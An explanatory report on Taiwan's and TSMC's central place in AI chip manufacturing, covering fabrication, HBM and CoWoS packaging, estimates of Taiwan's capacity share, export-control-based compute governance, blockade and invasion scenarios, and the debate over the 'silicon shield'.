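# Taiwan, TSMC and the Security of the World's AI Chip Supply

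## What TSMC does and why AI depends on it

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, or TSMC, makes computer chips that other companies design. Its headquarters and most of its factories are in Taiwan, an island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory. Most of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems come from TSMC, so a blockade of the island, a war over it or heavy political pressure on its government could cut off the supply or change who receives it. Some people believe that the world's need for these chips protects Taiwan, an idea called the silicon shield. Others want to use control over the chips to regulate AI, and their plans depend on where the factories are and who has authority over them.

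TSMC served 534 customers and manufactured 12,682 different products in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*. AI has become the centre of its business. High-performance computing made up 68% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and smartphones 21%, according to Zheng's news report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). High-performance computing includes AI chips and other processors for data centres and personal computers.

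### How an AI accelerator comes to exist

An AI accelerator is a chip for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). No company makes one from start to finish. Nvidia owns no chip factory at all: in its annual report, filed in February 2026, Nvidia says that it relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. For the four leading US designers, whose supply chains Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks, the main companies at each step are these:

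| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States (Micron) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and others | Mostly Taiwan |

Customers commit to a manufacturer early, when they design the chip. Their engineers lay out the circuits with specialised software, most of it American, following rules specific to one company's manufacturing process. A customer that lost access to TSMC could not simply send the same files to another manufacturer. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, has said that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip on a new process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns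 despite another record setting quarter*.

Factories called fabs make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* describes a process of hundreds of tightly controlled steps. Machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern, etch away material, implant ions, heat the wafer, clean it and polish it flat, then repeat the cycle for the next layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. MacroPolo, a research group on China's economy, says each one costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build.

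The industry names its processes in nanometres (nm). The numbers no longer measure any part of the chip, but a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuitry into the same area. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* places Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on TSMC processes called 4N and 4NP, Google's TPUv6 and Amazon's Trainium2 on 5 nm, and Google's TPUv7 and AMD's MI350 on 3 nm. None of these chips uses TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, which entered high-volume production in the last quarter of 2025, as Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). "Leading edge" can therefore mean different things in different statistics, and the process that matters most for AI is often a generation or so behind the newest.

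A processor this fast is of little use unless data reaches it quickly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) speeds up the transfer by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the cost of the components that Epoch AI tracks. South Korean companies dominate HBM production, but TSMC uses some of its 3 nm capacity to make the base dies on which memory stacks sit.

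Packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which makes their connections far denser and shorter than in conventional packaging. According to Epoch AI's analysis, packaging limited the output of AI chips more than fabrication did from late 2024 to early 2025, and then memory became the tightest constraint. Finished packages go to contract manufacturers, which test them and build them into servers.

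The whole sequence takes months. Epoch AI assumes in its supply chain model that fabrication happens roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships, and packaging roughly eight weeks before. If a fab stopped production, buyers would notice some weeks later, as long as the later steps kept running.

### The foundry model

TSMC was the first company to work solely as a foundry, manufacturing chips for other companies to sell. Its founder, Morris Chang, spent about three decades in the American chip industry, mostly at Texas Instruments, before moving to Taiwan in 1985 to run the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a government laboratory. Within weeks, K.T. Li, a minister, asked him to write a plan for a semiconductor company and gave him about four days.

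In the Computer History Museum's *Oral history of Morris Chang* (2007), Chang says Taiwan had little strength in research, circuit design, sales or intellectual property. The chip technology that the institute licensed from the American company RCA in 1975 was already about a generation old, and by 1987 the laboratory was two and a half generations behind the leaders. Taiwan's one possible strength was manufacturing wafers. A company that only manufactured would need no designs of its own and only a small sales force, so Chang settled on a pure foundry as "the least evil choice".

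At first, hardly anybody needed a foundry. The big chip companies made their own wafers and outsourced only overflow orders, which they took back as soon as they had room. But Chang had seen designers at his former employers give up on starting companies because they could not raise the money for a fab. A foundry might let them start those companies without one, and they would then become its customers. The Dutch company Philips was the only significant investor willing to join. TSMC opened in 1987 and relied largely on overflow orders until about 1991, when "fabless" companies, which design chips but own no factory, began to multiply.

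Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, describes Taiwan's rise as a story of strategic foresight. That description fits the government's long investment in training engineers and in the Hsinchu industrial park, which drew many Taiwanese engineers back from the United States. It fits the decision to found TSMC less well, since Chang said he had only hoped for the rise of the fabless industry and had not foreseen it.

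TSMC sells no chips under its own name, so Nvidia or Qualcomm can give it their designs without helping a rival. Orders from hundreds of customers also keep its expensive machines busy and help pay for the next manufacturing process, which brings in more customers. As a result, competing companies now depend on the same factories.

### Why few companies can keep up

The expense of building a leading-edge fab alone rules out most entrants. Before 2 nm production began, the consulting firm IBS estimated that a 2 nm fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion, $8 billion more than a 3 nm fab (TechSpot, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*). A company that wants to stay at the leading edge has to keep building new fabs. On its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC raised its capital budget for that year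 to between $60 billion and $64 billion.

More money does not make expansion much faster, however. Wei told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. TSMC now puts the total at five to seven years, including process development. Wei has an obvious interest in telling investors that rivals cannot catch up quickly, but the rivals' record supports him. Samsung and Intel both fell behind despite having ample money and decades of experience. The usual problem is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A manufacturer with poor yield bears the cost of the whole wafer but can sell only part of it. *Clash of the Foundries* (Patel and Koch, 2024) reported that Samsung had suffered from poor yields ever since its 7 nm process and that Intel was still early in its recovery. Intel has since begun production on a process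 it calls 18A, but at the start of 2026 it was using the process only for its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

Much of the know-how that raises yield comes from running a process day after day, and it is hard to transfer. Taiwan's fabs also have suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs close by, and staff who move between these firms take their methods with them. To measure the advantage, McKinsey Global Institute compared the cost of similar fabs in Taiwan, mainland China, Germany and the United States. Equipment and materials cost about the same everywhere, and the differences came from labour and the pace of work. Labour explained about half of the cost gap between Taiwan and the United States, and construction, excluding equipment, cost at least twice as much in the United States and Europe. The comparison used an older 28 nm process, so its figures do not apply directly to AI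 chips, but leading-edge production probably requires more of a workforce. When TSMC opened its plant in Arizona, it struggled to hire, and Klingler-Vidra reports that it flew in thousands of workers from Taiwan to help train local staff.

TSMC told investors that it starts each new process in Taiwan because the fab has to work closely with the research staff who developed the process.

### Chokepoints and compute governance

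A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that whoever controls it can cut others off. Taiwan's fabs and ASML's machines are both examples. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) argues that control over such bottlenecks can give states and companies power that does not come directly from military superiority. Having so few suppliers also makes everyone downstream vulnerable, since an earthquake or a war can cut off supply even if nobody intends it.

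Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking, limiting or putting conditions on access to the chips it runs on. Its supporters argue that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy at almost no cost and send anywhere. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, inspect and stop at a border, and a developer needs very large numbers of them to train an advanced model. Only a few firms make them, so a government can reach most of the supply by regulating those firms.

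The United States already does this through export controls. In August 2022 it announced licensing requirements that covered sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to customers in China, and later rules set limits based on measures such as processing performance and memory bandwidth. In February 2026 it licensed small shipments of the H200 to specific Chinese customers on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States. No comparable check is possible for an algorithm. These controls work only while advanced chips come from places whose governments align their export rules with those of the United States, which can be called allied control. Taiwan is the most important of these places, and its future is the most disputed.

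### Taiwan's status and the forms a crisis could take

The Republic of China governed mainland China until 1949, when it lost a civil war to the Communist Party. Its government withdrew to Taiwan, which it had administered since 1945. The Communists founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing and have never ruled the island. Taiwan today elects its own president and legislature and has its own armed forces and currency, but only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with it. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. It says it prefers peaceful unification but has refused to rule out force. A 2005 law provides for "non-peaceful means" in certain circumstances, including formal secession. Taiwan's government rejects Beijing's claim and says the island's people should decide its future.

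The United States switched its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It acknowledges, but does not endorse, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China, and it opposes any attempt to change the situation by force. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, it supplies Taiwan with defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist coercion against the island, but the act does not commit American forces to fight. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, aims to deter Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring independence by leaving both unsure whether the United States would defend Taiwan.

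Analysts usually distinguish three forms of Chinese military or paramilitary action:

- In a quarantine, Chinese vessels, probably from the coast guard, stop and inspect ships in the name of law enforcement, short of a declared act of war.
- In a blockade, China stops ships by military force or the threat of it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, uses the word more broadly, for any Chinese effort to interdict shipping to Taiwan.
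- In an invasion, Chinese troops land and try to take the island.

Any of them could affect the fabs even if no fighting took place nearby. Chipmaking needs uninterrupted electricity and a steady supply of specialty gases and chemicals, and Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel. When conflict in the Middle East disrupted energy markets in 2026, TSMC reassured investors in April that the government had secured supplies of liquefied natural gas through at least May.

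A crisis could end in denial, in which Taiwan's fabs stop and nobody gets their chips, or in capture, in which a new holder gets the fabs and can run them. An army that occupied a fab could not run it if the engineers had left and foreign suppliers had stopped shipping. Political pressure could also change which customers TSMC serves while its ownership stays the same and its fabs run normally.

Nobody has blockaded or invaded Taiwan since it became the centre of advanced chipmaking, so researchers have only indirect evidence of how such a crisis would go. War games, in which experts play out a conflict move by move, help to show what a plan depends on but not how likely a war is. Economists model the cost of losing a year of Taiwanese chips, and their estimates depend heavily on how quickly they assume others could fill the gap. Forecasters give probabilities but have no run of similar events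 to check them against. Earthquakes, power cuts and past chip shortages show how fabs and their customers respond to real shocks, but in all of them the suppliers were trying to help. The best evidence on whether capturing the fabs could succeed comes from engineering and trade: which machines need foreign parts and service, and how far Chinese chipmakers have got without them. Company accounts and export rules record where production is today and who has authority over it, but companies can still change the plans they announce.

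## How much of AI chip production takes place in Taiwan

TSMC makes almost all of the AI accelerators that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, and still makes most of them in Taiwan. An exact percentage is hard to give because TSMC does not disclose each fab's output or the size of each customer's orders. People usually quote figures that are easier to measure, such as TSMC's share of foundry revenue or Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chip capacity. These figures differ by tens of percentage points, and most leave out advanced packaging.

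Figures for TSMC and figures for Taiwan also measure different things. TSMC has working fabs in the United States and Japan, and Taiwan has other foundries, such as United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), and memory plants owned by the American company Micron. A blockade would threaten every fab on the island, whoever owns it, but TSMC's fab in Arizona could keep running for at least a while.

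### TSMC's share of foundry revenue

The most widely quoted figures are estimates of the world's foundry revenue from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei. TSMC had revenue of $122.5 billion in 2025, or 69.9% of the total, up from 64.4% in 2024 (Chang and Huang, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). Samsung came second with 7.2%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.3%. TSMC's share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). In *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, puts the combined share of Taiwanese foundries at more than 78%.

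These are all shares of revenue. They cover every kind of chip that foundries make, from AI accelerators to cheap parts for household appliances, and they include what TSMC earns at its fabs abroad. They exclude chips that a company makes for itself, which leaves out most of Intel's production. The research firm IDC uses a broader market that adds such companies (except memory makers), packaging and testing firms, and makers of photomasks, the stencils for printing chip patterns. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) puts TSMC's share of that market at 44% for 2026. The difference between 44% and 72.5% comes mostly from how the market is defined.

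High prices also raise TSMC's revenue share. TSMC increased its 2026 prices on all processes at 5/4 nm and newer, according to EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026*, and Zeng puts the increase at more than 5%. With no change in any foundry's output, a 5% price rise would lift TSMC's share from 69.9% by about one percentage point. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC shipped slightly fewer wafers than in the previous quarter, but its revenue grew by 2% because demand for 3 nm chips raised its average price.

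TSMC can charge so much partly because customers have few alternatives. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), so production costs took up only about a third of its revenue. Supply-chain sources in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought the company had become more open about using its bargaining power. Higher prices explain only part of TSMC's growth, because its shipments also rose in the second quarter of 2026, along with its average price, according to *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026). But since a TSMC wafer sells for far more than the average foundry wafer, the company's share of wafers must be well below its share of revenue.

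### The origin of the 90% claim

Many articles and speeches say that Taiwan makes about 90%, or over 90%, of the world's most advanced chips. A recent example, Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), gives neither a year nor a process for the figure. The claim appears to go back to *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, April 2021), a study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. The study used a database of fabs from SEMI, another industry association, to sort the world's capacity by location and type of chip. It found that Taiwan had 92% of the 2019 capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) on processes below 10 nm, and South Korea had 8%.

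So the original figure was a share of capacity, meaning the number of wafers that fabs could process, for one class of chip in one year. That class made up about 2% of the world's total wafer capacity.

The cut-off also excluded Intel, which in 2019 called its newest process 10 nm although its transistors were about as dense as those of TSMC's 7 nm process. Intel's American fabs therefore counted towards the next class, 10 to 22 nm, in which the United States had 43% of capacity. Intel later renamed an improved version of the process "Intel 7", but classifications still differed years later. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) lists Intel among three companies able to make chips below 10 nm at commercial scale, while the follow-up to the 2021 study put US capacity below 10 nm at zero for 2022.

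That follow-up from the same two organisations, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser et al., 2024), used the same cut-off and put Taiwan at 69% and South Korea at 31% for 2022. Growth at Samsung may explain some of the change, but 23 percentage points is a large shift for three years, and the analysts may also have classified some fabs differently. The industry's own estimate had dropped far below 90% two years before the Stimson Center repeated the older number.

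Other estimates use different cut-offs. TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 68% of capacity at 16/14 nm and newer in 2023, and nearly 80% of capacity for the generations that use EUV lithography, according to I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence*. In September 2025, *The chip landscape*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), put capacity for logic chips below 20 nm at 1.55 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China. Taiwan has 56% of the three countries' combined capacity, so its share of the world total must be lower.

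| Year | Processes | Taiwan's share of capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Logic below 10 nm | 92% | Varas and colleagues |
| 2022 | Logic below 10 nm | 69% | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| 2023 | EUV generations (about 7 nm and newer) | Nearly 80% | I-Connect007 |
| 2023 | 16/14 nm and newer | 68% | I-Connect007 |
| 2025 | Logic below 20 nm | Under 56% | Calculated from OECD |

The lower figures include older processes that current AI accelerators do not use, and they count Intel's fabs, which mostly serve Intel. The EUV estimate is probably the most relevant of the five for AI, although it is three years old. All five rely on commercial databases. The OECD combined data from SEMI and TechInsights, and it warns that the information on what each fab can make is incomplete. It could not assign 375 fabs to any type of chip. These gaps matter less for advanced logic than for older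 chips, since 96% of the 48 advanced logic fabs in the data make only advanced logic. But the databases still depend on outsiders' estimates of information that TSMC and its rivals keep confidential.

If "most advanced" means the newest process class on the market, the 90% claim was false for some months from early 2026, when the only 2 nm-class chips on sale came from outside Taiwan. Intel and Samsung both launched 2 nm-class chips in the first quarter, the Panther Lake laptop processor and the Exynos 2600 phone processor, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC had begun volume production of its 2 nm chips in late 2025, but TechInsights did not expect the first device containing one until the third quarter of 2026.

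TSMC is now expanding faster than either rival. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* estimates that TSMC will be able to start about 90,000 2 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. Intel's main fab for its competing 18A process, in Arizona, should reach about 40,000 a month at full capacity. Taiwan would then have just under 70% of the two companies' combined capacity, and including Samsung would lower that share. TSMC wants to add 70% a year through 2028, so Taiwan's share of the newest class could rise again. Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 are not AI accelerators, so buyers of accelerators cannot use them as substitutes.

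### Taiwan's share of accelerators and their packaging

For AI accelerators themselves, the best evidence is which manufacturer each designer uses. Haver Analytics' *From Foundries to Fortunes* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that Nvidia gets all of its top-tier GPUs from TSMC. The claim is second-hand, but it agrees with Epoch AI's list, which shows only TSMC processes for the main accelerators.

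The share for the whole world is somewhat lower. Samsung has won orders for the Groq 3 LPU, an Nvidia chip for running trained models, and Chinese designers such as Huawei depend heavily on SMIC. Taiwan's share is also lower than TSMC's, because TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes chips in the 4 nm family, which includes Nvidia's Blackwell. Taiwan probably makes the large majority of the world's AI computing power, but an exact figure would be false precision.

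TSMC earns most of its wafer revenue from a few processes. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3 nm family brought in 33% and the 5 nm family, which includes 4 nm, another 28%, as 박 reported. The new 2 nm process brought in 8%. These are not shares of AI production, because phone and computer processors use the same lines, but AI chips have taken up much of the capacity. TSMC expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI accelerators in 2026 as in 2022. TrendForce found the 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines completely full in the second quarter of 2026. If one of these fabs stopped, TSMC would have little idle capacity elsewhere to replace its output.

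Advanced packaging is the second bottleneck. TSMC runs 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan and has raised its CoWoS target to 125,000 wafers a month. An American packaging plant is still at the planning stage. Until TSMC or a partner packages accelerators in the United States in large numbers, most processors from the Arizona fab will have to go to Taiwan for packaging before anyone can use them. Counting wafers by fab location would attribute those chips to the United States, even though a blockade of Taiwan could still hold them up.

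TSMC cannot meet the demand for packaging by itself, so it outsources some of the work, mainly to ASE, another Taiwanese company. According to Zeng, ASE tests chips while they are still on the wafer and mounts finished assemblies on their substrates, the small boards that connect a package to the rest of the computer. In October, 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026) reported that TSMC had found another partner for CoWoS. Outsourcing relieves the shortage, but it doesn't spread the risk beyond Taiwan when the work goes to plants like ASE's in Kaohsiung.

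General packaging statistics don't show this dependence. Varadarajan and colleagues found that mainland China and Taiwan together had nearly 60% of the world's capacity for assembly, testing and packaging in 2022. Most of that capacity handles ordinary chips, and a plant that packages chips for cars or washing machines cannot switch to CoWoS. Intel sells its own advanced packaging to other companies, but its foundry business earned only $307 million from outside customers in 2025, mainly for packaging.

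### The path of one Nvidia accelerator

A Blackwell GPU shows how these dependencies add up. Its processor consists of two very large chips that work as one. The companies keep confidential which fabs fill their orders, so the fab in the table is inferred from where TSMC runs the process that Blackwell uses.

| Step | Who does it and where | Ready substitute if Taiwan were cut off |
|---|---|---|
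| Design | Nvidia, mainly in the United States | Not needed; the work is outside Taiwan |
| Machines and materials | ASML in the Netherlands for EUV; Japan for most light-sensitive chemicals | **None for EUV machines**, but they come from outside Taiwan |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, 4NP process, probably at Fab 18 in Tainan | **None at scale**; only the Arizona fab runs a closely related process |
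| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, mainly in South Korea; Micron | Korean supply continues, but few plants elsewhere could package it |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, at its CoWoS plants in Taiwan | **None at scale** |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Wistron and other Taiwanese firms, in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere | Yes, at plants outside Taiwan |

Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, a version of TSMC's CoWoS packaging method. Small bridges of silicon inside a larger wiring layer carry the densest connections, which lets TSMC build bigger packages. A different packaging method would need a different layout for these connections, so Nvidia could not send the same parts to another company and get the same product back.

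Memory from South Korea arrives in Taiwan as finished stacks. If ships and aircraft could not reach the island, SK Hynix could keep making the stacks but would soon have nowhere to send them. HBM4, the generation of memory for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, uses base dies made with a foundry process. Samsung has begun producing these on its own 4 nm process, but SK Hynix works with TSMC. Some SK Hynix memory therefore also needs a part from TSMC before the finished stack goes to TSMC for packaging.

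Server assembly is the easiest of these steps to move. The firms that do it are mostly Taiwanese, but Foxconn and its competitors already have large plants in Mexico, the United States and other countries, so counting headquarters would overstate how much this step depends on Taiwan. The firms would need time to expand those plants and find parts, but they would not need a new manufacturing process. The difficulty would be getting enough GPUs to put in the servers.

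### Where the plants stand

TSMC's newest fabs and its advanced packaging plants all stand on Taiwan's western side, facing China, within about 300 kilometres of each other. Tom's Hardware gives the following sites, here in order from north to south:

| Place | Newest fabs | Advanced packaging plants |
|---|---|---|
| Longtan | – | AP3 |
| Hsinchu | Fab 20 (2 nm) | AP1 |
| Zhunan | – | AP6 (three plants) |
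| Taichung | Fab 25 (processes after 2 nm; under construction) | AP5 |
| Chiayi | – | AP7 |
| Tainan | Fab 18 (5 nm and 3 nm) | AP2 (three plants), AP8 |
| Kaohsiung | Fab 22 (2 nm) | – |

Tainan is the most important location for current accelerators. Fab 18 there has much of TSMC's capacity for the 5 nm and 3 nm families, with four sections for each. AP8, a packaging plant also in Tainan, should process more than 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, about a third of TSMC's target for all its plants.

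The 2 nm process depends less on one place. TSMC is starting production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, at opposite ends of the island, partly so that an earthquake or power failure at one site does not stop the other. It has also standardised its machines and production recipes to make it easier to move work between fabs. These precautions would help much less in a blockade than in a local accident, because both sites depend on Taiwan's ports and electricity grid.

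### How quickly Samsung or Intel could take over

Only Samsung and Intel come close to matching TSMC's processes, and both are stronger than they were two years ago. Zeng reports that yields on Samsung's 2 nm process are gradually improving. Besides the Groq order, Samsung has a long-term $16.5 billion contract with Tesla. Intel is producing laptop and data-centre processors on 18A, and large American designers have begun to evaluate a refined version, 18A-P. So customers consider alternatives to TSMC when they have time to plan.

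But neither company could absorb TSMC's orders in an emergency. TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion, nearly three times the value of Samsung's multi-year Tesla contract. TSMC's target for 3 nm capacity is 165,000 wafers a month, about four times what Intel's 18A fab should produce when it is complete. Intel also uses some of its capacity for its own products, and orders for Samsung's 5/4 nm lines had already increased markedly by late 2025. The Japanese start-up Rapidus is setting up 2 nm production in Hokkaido with government support, but it does not plan mass production before 2027.

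Another manufacturer could not start making Blackwell chips immediately, even if it had spare capacity and good yields. A chip design consists largely of ready-made blocks, such as small standard circuits, on-chip memory and interfaces to HBM, each designed for one manufacturer's process. To change manufacturers, engineers have to obtain or design new versions of these blocks, lay out the chip again and check its timing, power use and heat. They then order a new set of photomasks and wait months for trial wafers. If a trial chip has a serious fault, they have to correct the design and repeat some of these steps before the foundry can start raising the yield.

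Processes can differ greatly. Intel's 18A supplies power through the back of the chip, which changes where the wiring can go. TSMC's 2 nm process does not do this, and the company plans to introduce it in a later process called A16. By contrast, TSMC kept the design rules of a new, cheaper variant of its 3 nm process compatible with an earlier one so that customers could reuse their design blocks with little extra work. Even when TSMC moves a product between its own fabs, customers may have to test and approve it again.

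Wei's estimate of two to three years for design work therefore seems plausible for a customer starting from scratch. A company that already has a product at Samsung or Intel could move faster, since it would need more wafers of an existing design. In the first year without supply from Taiwan, most of the extra chips would probably come from such products and TSMC's Arizona fab, as far as packaging capacity allowed.

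Replacing all of Taiwan's foundries would be a much bigger task. Varas and colleagues estimated that building enough capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion. Their study also argued for a $50 billion American subsidy programme, so its sponsors had an interest in showing how exposed the United States was. But the estimate may well be too low today, because it dates from before the AI boom, when Taiwan's foundries had combined annual revenue of about $42 billion, less than TSMC's current quarterly revenue.

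## The silicon shield argument and its critics

The idea of a silicon shield goes back to Craig Addison, a technology journalist in Hong Kong. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) noted that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. He argued that if China attacked, companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco would lose suppliers they relied on, and technology shares would lose trillions of dollars. He thought that Jiang Zemin, then China's president, must know this even if its military officers did not, because Jiang had trained as an engineer and had been minister of electronics.

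The argument consists of two claims: that China would hold back because an attack would disrupt the supply of chips, and that the United States would step in to protect that supply. People who repeat the first claim today usually mean that China needs the chips itself, but Addison wrote almost nothing about China's own needs. He expected the damage to fall on American and Japanese companies, and he thought this made American action to protect Taiwan "highly probable". Either claim could fail without the other. For example, China could stop needing Taiwan's chips while the United States remained willing to fight for them.

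In the Taipei Times (2001) the following May, Addison went further and called American intervention "certain". More than 300 American chip designers got over half their wafers from Taiwanese foundries. Addison expected executives such as Michael Dell, a friend of President George W. Bush, to press the White House to protect their supplies.

In *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield*, Addison (2022) recalled that the theory had rested on Taiwan producing 90% of the world's IT products, which is hard to reconcile with his ranking Taiwan third in 2000. In both accounts, he meant computers and their parts in general. The 90% that people now cite in support of the shield is Taiwan's share of advanced chips, a different figure that comes from a much later study.

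### China's need for the chips

The first claim looked sound until a few years ago. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) called TSMC China's most important chip supplier and cited an estimate that China produced only 6% of the semiconductors it used in 2020. An attack that halted production at TSMC would therefore have shut down much of China's own electronics industry.

American export controls have since cut China off from most of the advanced part of this trade. TSMC could still accept some advanced orders from Chinese designers, after checking that the chips fell outside the controls, until new rules ended that practice on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC has ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains an American licence. Some Chinese AI chip designers had used its 7 nm process until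 then. They can generally still order chips at 28 nm and 40 nm, but not those that need high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

China would still lose a great deal if Taiwan's fabs stopped production. Its factories assemble phones and computers with processors that TSMC makes for foreign designers such as Apple and MediaTek, and some Chinese AI companies use Nvidia chips obtained under licence or through smugglers. But the United States now has far more to lose when it comes to advanced AI chips.

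The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. If they expect to lose access to goods they depend on, that dependence can become a reason to fight. Since 2022, Chinese leaders have had good reason to expect their access to advanced chips to get worse. A threat to cut off supplies also deters only if the supplies keep coming in peacetime, and the United States has already carried out much of that threat.

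Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, discuss Copeland's theory but believe the supply chain still deters China, for a different reason. If TSMC needed nothing from abroad, they argue, its fabs would make an invasion more attractive, because China could seize them and catch up with the world's best chipmakers at once. But TSMC depends on ASML's lithography machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. China controls none of these, so it could not expect to take over production by seizing the island. They contrast the fabs with oil and farmland, which a conqueror can use.

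The deterrent they describe would work against a government that wanted to capture Taiwan's fabs for its own use, but not against one that would be content to deny them to others.

### America's need for the chips

The United States depends far more on Taiwan than it did when Addison wrote. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, and OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first in-house chip, according to *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, which Sherry Hsiao wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026. The United States also has a military interest in Taiwan, because TSMC makes chips for the F-35 fighter and for secure communications networks, according to a CSIS study cited in Liu's *Beyond the Silicon Shield*.

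Taiwan's government encourages Americans to think in these terms. In March 2026 Vice President Hsiao Bi-khim called Taiwan and the United States "indispensable, complementary partners" in AI (Fang, 2026, *Taiwan VP Says Island Is Key US AI Partner*). The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable AI can make it unstoppable* makes the case more directly, arguing that if the world also relied on Taiwan for AI infrastructure and research, coercing the island would become riskier for China and other countries would have more reason to help defend it.

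A strong interest in Taiwan's chips does not guarantee that the United States would fight for them. Addison's main precedent was the Gulf War of 1991, which he thought the United States fought more for Kuwait's oil than for its freedom. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its army was far weaker than China's is now. Oil fields also survive war better than fabs do. Kuwait's wells were producing again within a few years, even though Iraqi troops had set hundreds of them on fire. A war to save Taiwan's fabs might well ruin them, cutting off the supply of chips even if American forces won.

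An older precedent suggests that economic dependence does not guarantee intervention. When the American Civil War began in 1861, the Confederacy produced about three-quarters of the world's cotton and expected Britain and France to intervene for the sake of their textile mills, but neither did. Tang Meng Kit, an aerospace engineer in Singapore, cites this history in Ketagalan Media (2026) as a warning to Taiwan. European manufacturers had stockpiles and found new suppliers in Egypt and India, though at considerable cost. Once the war became a war over slavery, helping the South was also politically impossible.

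Tang does not conclude that the shield is useless. Chips are much harder to replace than cotton, and Taiwan has not withheld them to coerce other countries, as the Confederacy did with cotton. He thinks this gives Taiwan time, which it should use to stay ahead in technology, limit what it moves abroad and tie its chip exports to security agreements. Liu, who teaches at National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, is similarly cautious. He thinks the shield depends on circumstances that other governments are trying to change, and reports that senior Taiwanese science officials want the most advanced process research to stay on the island.

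Others doubt that the chips make any difference to Washington. Julien Oeuillet, a journalist in Taiwan, called the shield a myth in the Taipei Times. He argued that the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945 because of its location, and would want the same if Taiwan's economy were as small as Guam's. He also thought the idea was bad publicity because it presents Taiwan as a blackmailer and its friends as caring more about electronics than about 23 million people.

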